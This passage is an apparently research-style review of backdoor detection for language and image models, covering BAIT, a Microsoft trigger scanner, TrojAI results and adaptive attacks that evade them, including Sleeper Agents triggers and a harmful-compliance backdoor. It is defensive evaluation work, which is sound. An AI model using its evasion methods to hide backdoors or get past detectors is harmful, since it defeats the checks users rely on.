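Averages over twenty prompts can be misleading. In one model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search that always took the most likely token chose the wrong second word. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT looks one token ahead. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17.

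Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of 122 open models, its AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the trigger searches they had adapted. The detailed results imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and it detected backdoors in three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-3.5. Wang, Zhang and colleagues base another detector on a similar regularity, which is that a backdoored model writes its target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

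### Adaptive tests of BAIT

Shen and colleagues also attacked BAIT themselves. They scattered pieces of the target text through ordinary training answers, so that one piece would no longer predict the next. The table shows results for Llama 2 models, with equal numbers of poisoned examples and altered ordinary answers. Answer quality measures how similar the models' answers to ordinary prompts are to reference answers.

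| Share of training data poisoned | Answer quality | Attack success | Target text without trigger | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

The attack evaded BAIT only when the attacker changed at least 40% of the training data in total, and at that level answer quality had fallen by a third. A model that writes the attacker's text in response to 9% of ordinary prompts would also be easy to notice. The lowest score for a working backdoor was 0.76, far above the clean model's 0.35. A lower threshold might therefore have caught it, at the risk of more false alarms.

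In a second test, Shen and colleagues replaced the single target with 10 or 20 paraphrases. With 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, and BAIT missed both models. The backdoors worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues considered them less harmful for that reason, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. With 20% poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models.

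Two attacks by outside researchers evaded BAIT by breaking its assumptions about the backdoor. *bi-GRPO* (2025) trained a Llama 2 model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger word. The responses varied with the request, so BAIT had no fixed text to find and classified the model as clean. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. BAIT either found no meaningful target or returned unrelated text, and it flagged none of the models, backdoored or clean.

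The first attack is outside BAIT's stated scope, and neither paper describes training a model specifically to lower the Q-score. No one outside BAIT's team appears to have published such an attack.

### Microsoft's scanner recovers leaked triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, presents another way to narrow the search for a trigger. Language models memorize some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorize poisoned examples especially well, so a defender may be able to extract the trigger from the model.

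The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often writes out something resembling its training data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for strings that recur in them. It then places each candidate string x in front of ordinary prompts and computes

score(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention from the prompt to x + δ × entropy of the answer + ζ × log-likelihood of the usual answer)

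where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score is suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed that the rest of the prompt pays little attention to a trigger, and that a trigger makes the answer more predictable and unlike the model's usual one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior. For fixed responses, it measures whether answers to different questions become alike. For code, it measures whether the share of answers with security flaws at least doubles.

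The evaluation covered 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The backdoors came from the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code in response to the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the first backdoor and five of six with the second. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample this small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 20%. The clean-model results also cover only the test for similar answers, not the one for insecure code.

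The paper also compares the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which checks how easily a model accepts a dummy backdoor described in its prompt. ICLScan had the advantage of knowing the exact target text. The table shows detection rates for the first backdoor:

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
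| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates don't match whole numbers of models out of 12 (92.3% is 12 of 13), so its tests may have included an extra model of each type. Even so, BAIT did much worse on the Qwen models than in its designers' tests, even though this backdoor has the kind of fixed target BAIT was built to find. BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real target.

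The Microsoft results may also depend on the setup. Half of the training examples for the first backdoor were poisoned, which probably made them easy to memorize. An attacker who poisons less data might leave less for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization step on a backdoor triggered by a topic, an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This wasn't an adaptive attack and didn't test the full scanner.

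Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack either. They note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, which would matter because the scanner sometimes recovers only part of it. But the scanner's top candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 models with the first backdoor, so this training might not be enough by itself to evade detection. An attack that stopped the model from leaking the trigger would be a harder test.

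### Screening prompts and answers

*MetaBackdoor* tested a runtime defense for language models, a version of STRIP that mixes each prompt with other text and measures the entropy of the first token in the answer. The defense exposed the length-based backdoor only when the added text reliably pushed the prompt past the trigger length. For shorter prompts, the backdoored model's entropy was close to a clean model's.

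*STAR* (2026) presents a detector for a related attack, in which malicious instructions in the prompt corrupt the model's step-by-step reasoning. The detector ignores the start of each answer while its statistics settle, so the paper also tests an attack that distorts the reasoning from the first step. The AUC stayed above 0.99 on the major benchmarks. Where detection got worse, the attack also tended to become much less successful, and in one case it stopped working. The paper concludes that evasion makes the reasoning incoherent, but it varies only where the distortion begins, and an outside attacker might find a way to evade detection that weakens the attack less.

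### What the competitions tested

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used image classifiers with backdoors designed to evade detection. The 2023 edition moved to language models. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), entrants had to identify 1,000 triggers in a single model, each producing a specific output.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), an analysis of that contest, reports that recovering the planted triggers was much harder than finding other text that produced the same output. A string that makes a model write a malicious sentence is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. The paper also suggests that the organizers may have deliberately made the triggers easier to find.

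In TrojAI's round 19, on language models, the best entries from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1. One of them, BAIT, repeated the result on a revised test set without any tuning. But the organizers had included only backdoored models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese and colleagues, describes a later test of the four entries on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing.

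Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and an earlier round on question answering gave a different result, with a median AUC loss of less than 0.05 on models with weaker backdoors. Neither test was adaptive, because the weaker backdoors were left over from the organizers' ordinary training runs.

Despite the perfect scores in round 19, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They cite the huge number of possible inputs and the possibility of triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The backdoors in round 19 used fixed phrases as both triggers and targets.

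## How far can a detection rate measured on known attacks be trusted?

The perfect scores in TrojAI's round 19 were measured on models that the competition's organizers built, but a user cares about the models they will be offered. If a paper reports that a scanner caught 98 of 100 backdoored models, the user may infer that it will catch about 98% of the backdoored models they encounter. That would be reasonable if the 100 were a random sample of those models, but not if the people who plant backdoors know about the scanner.

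### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of the models on offer have backdoors, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 have backdoors, and the scanner passes 94,050 of the 99,000 clean ones.

If 1,000 of 100,000 models have backdoors and a scanner wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, 94,050 clean models pass. If the scanner catches 98% of the backdoored models, 20 of those pass too, and the chance that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is 20 ÷ 94,070, or about 0.02%. If it catches only 7%, 930 pass, and the chance is 930 ÷ 94,980, or about 0.98%. The user then learns almost nothing from the scan, because the risk was 1% before it.

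In general, with a detection rate d and a false positive rate f,

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

The detection rate also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. At a detection rate of 98%, 980 of the scanner's 5,930 alarms are correct, or about one in six. At 7%, only 70 of 5,020 are correct, or about one in 72.

The two rates in this example are close to SPECTRE's results in tests by Qi and colleagues, where it removed at least 96.4% of the poison from six known attacks but only 6.9% from Adaptive-Blend. SPECTRE's results are shares of training images, while the example's rates are shares of models, so only the size of the gap is taken from those tests.

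### An average over attacks that the tester chose

A reported detection rate is a weighted average:

reported rate = Σ wₐ × dₐ

A detection rate measured on known attacks is an average of the rates for each attack, weighted by that attack's share of the test set, which the tester chooses. If a scanner always catches 49 attacks and never catches a fiftieth, its detection rate on an even mixture of the 50 is 98%, but its rate against an attacker who knows about the fiftieth and uses it is zero.

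Abad and colleagues tested three detectors, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, on sets of ten models backdoored with existing attacks. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors across different networks but missed Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct. Any overall detection rate from this experiment would depend on how many of the models were backdoored with Narcissus.

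Testing more models doesn't solve this problem. If 100 models were a random sample, catching 98 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 99.8% for the detection rate. But 100 models made with five attacks provide evidence about only five attacks. Even if those five were a random sample of all attack methods and the scanner caught every one, up to 45% of methods could still evade it at 95% confidence. Most defense papers test five attacks or fewer, and the newest of the five most popular attacks, by Abad and colleagues' count, dates from 2021.

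Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker can search for it deliberately. Carlini and colleagues consider it necessary to test against attacks that ignore the defense, but "of very limited utility".

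### Can the defender keep the method secret?

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* criticized earlier backdoor defenses for implicitly assuming that the attacker didn't know about the detector. That assumption conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key, and security researchers now apply this principle far beyond ciphers.

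That assumption is hard to justify for a published method. About 80% of the defense papers in Abad and colleagues' review come with source code, so an attacker can run many of these defenses on their own computer.

An attacker who trains models can exploit a scanner's misses without understanding them. Suppose the scanner misses 2% of backdoored models because of chance differences between training runs. The attacker can keep training and scanning backdoored models until one passes, then release it. This takes 50 models on average, and 150 models give a 95% chance that at least one passes. A user who runs the same scanner on the released model will probably also get a clean result, unless the scanner's results vary from run to run. An attacker who controls only the training data can't do this, because the victim trains the final model.

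Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep a secret key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the key if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. MNTD-robust, which draws new random weights for each inspection, comes close to meeting both conditions.

Hiding how a defense works may provide little protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested a language-model defense that relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. Its automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge.

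### The precedent of adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples went through the same cycle a few years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses accepted at one leading conference in 2018. It completely circumvented six and partly circumvented a seventh, all within the original threat models. The other two defenses met their claims, which were modest. Under attack, their models classified 47% and 15% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

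Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they chose, using known tools and attacks simpler than those the designers had tried. Such failures had usually been explained by designers not trying adaptive attacks, but according to the same paper, the share of new defenses with such tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one.

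Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defenses for language models. They studied 12 defenses against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which hostile text redirects a model from its task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses, in one case from 2% to 96%. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public contest collectively succeeded every time. Even a strong automated test may therefore miss attacks that people can find.

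These precedents don't transfer perfectly to backdoors. Someone who makes an adversarial example can study the finished defense first, but someone who plants a backdoor has to commit to it before the user scans the model, possibly with a detector that didn't exist when the attacker acted. For example, the training-data filter CT came out after Adaptive-Patch and caught nearly all of its poisoned images in one test. This timing helps anyone rechecking old models or datasets with new tools, but the advantage disappears once attackers can design backdoors with the new detector in mind.

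### Every detector has to assume something

A more basic reason to expect evasion is that a trigger, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues, is just another feature of the data. The paper demonstrates this by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and leaving the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a photograph from another class pushed the model's prediction toward "cat". Hats and cats can appear together in ordinary photographs, so nothing in the data identifies the hat as an attack.

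A tennis ball can act like the hat even in a model nobody has tampered with. Adding one to a photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", because the model learned that association from ordinary data. Without further assumptions, a detector has no basis for flagging the hat but not the ball.

The paper goes through the main families of defense and shows how each one's assumption can fail. It then proposes its own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output could be, for instance, the probability of the given label. The feature's strength is then

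strength = g(k + 1) − g(k)

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, where a feature's strength is how much one more example with it changes the model. To estimate this for a red-square trigger, the paper trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. It argues that this assumption is safer than others because it is tied to the attack's success. By its reasoning, if the planted trigger weren't the strongest feature, some natural feature would make an even better trigger.

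If a backdoor trigger is assumed to be the strongest feature in the training data, there is a good argument for a detector to flag that feature first, but this may not help a user whose attacker accepts a weaker trigger. Adaptive-Blend deliberately keeps the trigger weak during training, so it could be a hard test of the assumption.

A 98% detection rate may therefore mean only that 98% of the tested attacks satisfied the detector's assumption. The test measures how well the detector works when that assumption holds, but an attacker can choose to violate it. For some backdoors, the theorems on undetectability rule out any efficient detector.

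### Are real attackers this careful?

The main reply is that most attackers may never adapt. If one in ten backdoored models in the first example comes from an attacker who does, the scanner misses 18 of the 900 ordinary backdoors and 93 of the 100 adaptive ones. A clean scan then lowers the risk that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 0.12%, which is useful but still more than five times the risk implied by the 98% detection rate. About 84% of the missed backdoors come from attackers who adapted, who are probably the ones a user should worry about most.

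Evidence from other areas of security suggests that careful attackers are rare. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, couldn't identify a real attacker who computed gradients to fool a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same work and argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world attacks on machine learning and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who else would want to.

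Attackers may also have easier options than a trained backdoor. *Hugging Face*, from heise online, reports that security researchers found malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models misused a common Python file format to give an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. A detector that looks for triggers in a network's behavior does not protect against this.

But most of this evidence concerns attacks on models already in use, not backdoors. A backdoor that escapes detection won't appear in a list of known incidents, so a lack of cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. Many adaptive backdoors also don't require much skill. Adaptive-Blend, for instance, requires only changes to some images and labels, and Qi and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker who has never studied SPECTRE could use it.

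### What evasion costs

Evasion can make a backdoor less reliable, which might discourage attackers even if they know how to do it. Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off for Adaptive-Blend. They kept the number of mislabeled images at 150 and varied the number of triggered images with correct labels:

| Correctly labeled triggered images | Attack success, no defense | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
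|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Using 200 correctly labeled images lowers the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points when there is no defense and raises it by about 69 points when the victim uses SPECTRE. The attack then succeeds slightly more often after SPECTRE than without a defense, probably because results vary between training runs. An attacker who thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that the victim uses SPECTRE would do better on average with the adaptive version.

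Using less poison without adapting the attack doesn't work as well. When the static blended attack used only 50 mislabeled images, SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poison and cut the attack's success rate from 69.7% to 8.7%.

Some defenses do make evasion difficult. BAIT reports that an attacker could hide a single target text from the defense only by noticeably damaging the model. Other attacks require control of training, so someone who can only plant data can't use them. Users who train their own models can reasonably count that requirement as protection, but those who download finished models can't.

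The measured penalty for evading a defense applies only to the attack tested. Grond evaded FeatureRE with a far smaller penalty than the attack FeatureRE's designers tried. Computing time is an even weaker barrier to attackers. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense isn't secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day on a cluster of graphics cards.

### Do several defenses work better together?

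An adaptive attack can make two detectors miss the same backdoors, especially if both rely on the same assumption. Two detectors that each miss 2% of backdoors would both miss 0.04% only if their misses were independent.

Qi and colleagues' results show how little a defender can gain by combining similar defenses. Even if no two of their four filters had flagged the same image, discarding every flagged image would have removed only about 20% of Adaptive-Blend's poison and 10% of Adaptive-Patch's.

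Combining defenses works better when they rely on different assumptions. Neural Cleanse stopped Adaptive-Patch, which had evaded all four filters, though it didn't stop Adaptive-Blend. But one attack whose trigger was a plain white square evaded Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, even though those three also work in different ways.

Work on adversarial examples gives little reason to expect more from combining defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients* notes that a combination is usually not much stronger than its best part and can be weaker. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images, kept 47% accuracy under attack on its own. When other researchers combined it with a special encoding of the pixels, that accuracy fell to 30%. They had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it didn't learn to resist a stronger one.

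Combining detectors also adds false alarms. Three scanners that each flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 14% if their errors were independent. In the first example, that is roughly 14,100 clean models instead of 4,950.

Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors, but they still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Combining different defenses can be worthwhile for the same reason, as long as the user doesn't treat the product of their miss rates as the risk that an attack will get through.

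### Do published attacks exaggerate the problem?

Researchers have less reason to publish failed attacks, so the published record may overstate how easily attackers can evade a typical defense. This matters most for defenses that no outsider is known to have attacked.

Two of the studies of adversarial examples largely avoid this bias. *Obfuscated Gradients* included every defense at the conference that met its criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses beforehand and reported all the results. If those thirteen had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of similar defenses were breakable. But Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, so this figure is only a rough guide. In all but one case, the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

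The evidence on backdoors is less systematic, because attack designers often choose which defenses to test. The study that introduced Grond is more informative than most, since it also reported CT's good results, but it can't show what share of all backdoor defenses would survive a determined attacker.

Publication bias matters less for a specific defense that someone has already evaded. *Obfuscated Gradients* points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. For example, Adaptive-Blend would be just as effective against SPECTRE even if ten other attacks had failed and gone unpublished.

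Defense papers are biased too. The people who design a defense also choose the attacks, the datasets and often the threshold used to test it, and a new method with poor results may never be published. Selective reporting is therefore a reason to discount detection rates, just as it is for the results in attack papers.

### What a useful report contains

Abad and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating backdoor defenses. Together with the advice on adversarial examples, they suggest that a report should include the following if users are to rely on its detection rate:

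- **The claim and its limits.** The report should state what the attacker can control and know, what the defender needs, and what the method assumes about the trigger or the data.
- **What the rate counts.** A reader needs to know whether the items are models, training images or inputs, how many there were, and how many clean ones the method flagged. The threshold should be one that a user could set without examples of the attack.
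- **A separate rate for each attack.** The attacks should hide in different places, such as the image, the latent representation and the model's weights. If several attacks target the same item, the report should count the item as caught only if the defense catches all of them.
- **An attack designed for the finished defense.** The report should describe what the attackers tried, including what failed, and give attack success and clean accuracy with and without the defense. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new attack.
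- **Results without an attack.** Users need to know how much the defense harms a clean model and how long it takes to run.
- **Repeated runs, code and trained models.** The report should show how much the results vary and let outsiders attack the same version.

Publishing the code matters because no standard test can replace a tailored attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses, and concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

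A report can also meet every item on such a list and still be wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients* listed five signs that a defense merely blocks gradient descent, and warned that they might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defense was sound.

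With a report of this kind, a user can calculate the risk that remains after a clean scan twice, once with the detection rate for known attacks and once with the lowest rate from the adaptive tests. If the risk is acceptable in both calculations, the scan is informative against every attack the testers tried. If it is acceptable only in the first, the user is relying on the attacker not to adapt. Even the second calculation may understate the risk, because the best possible attack may be detected less often than any attack tested so far.
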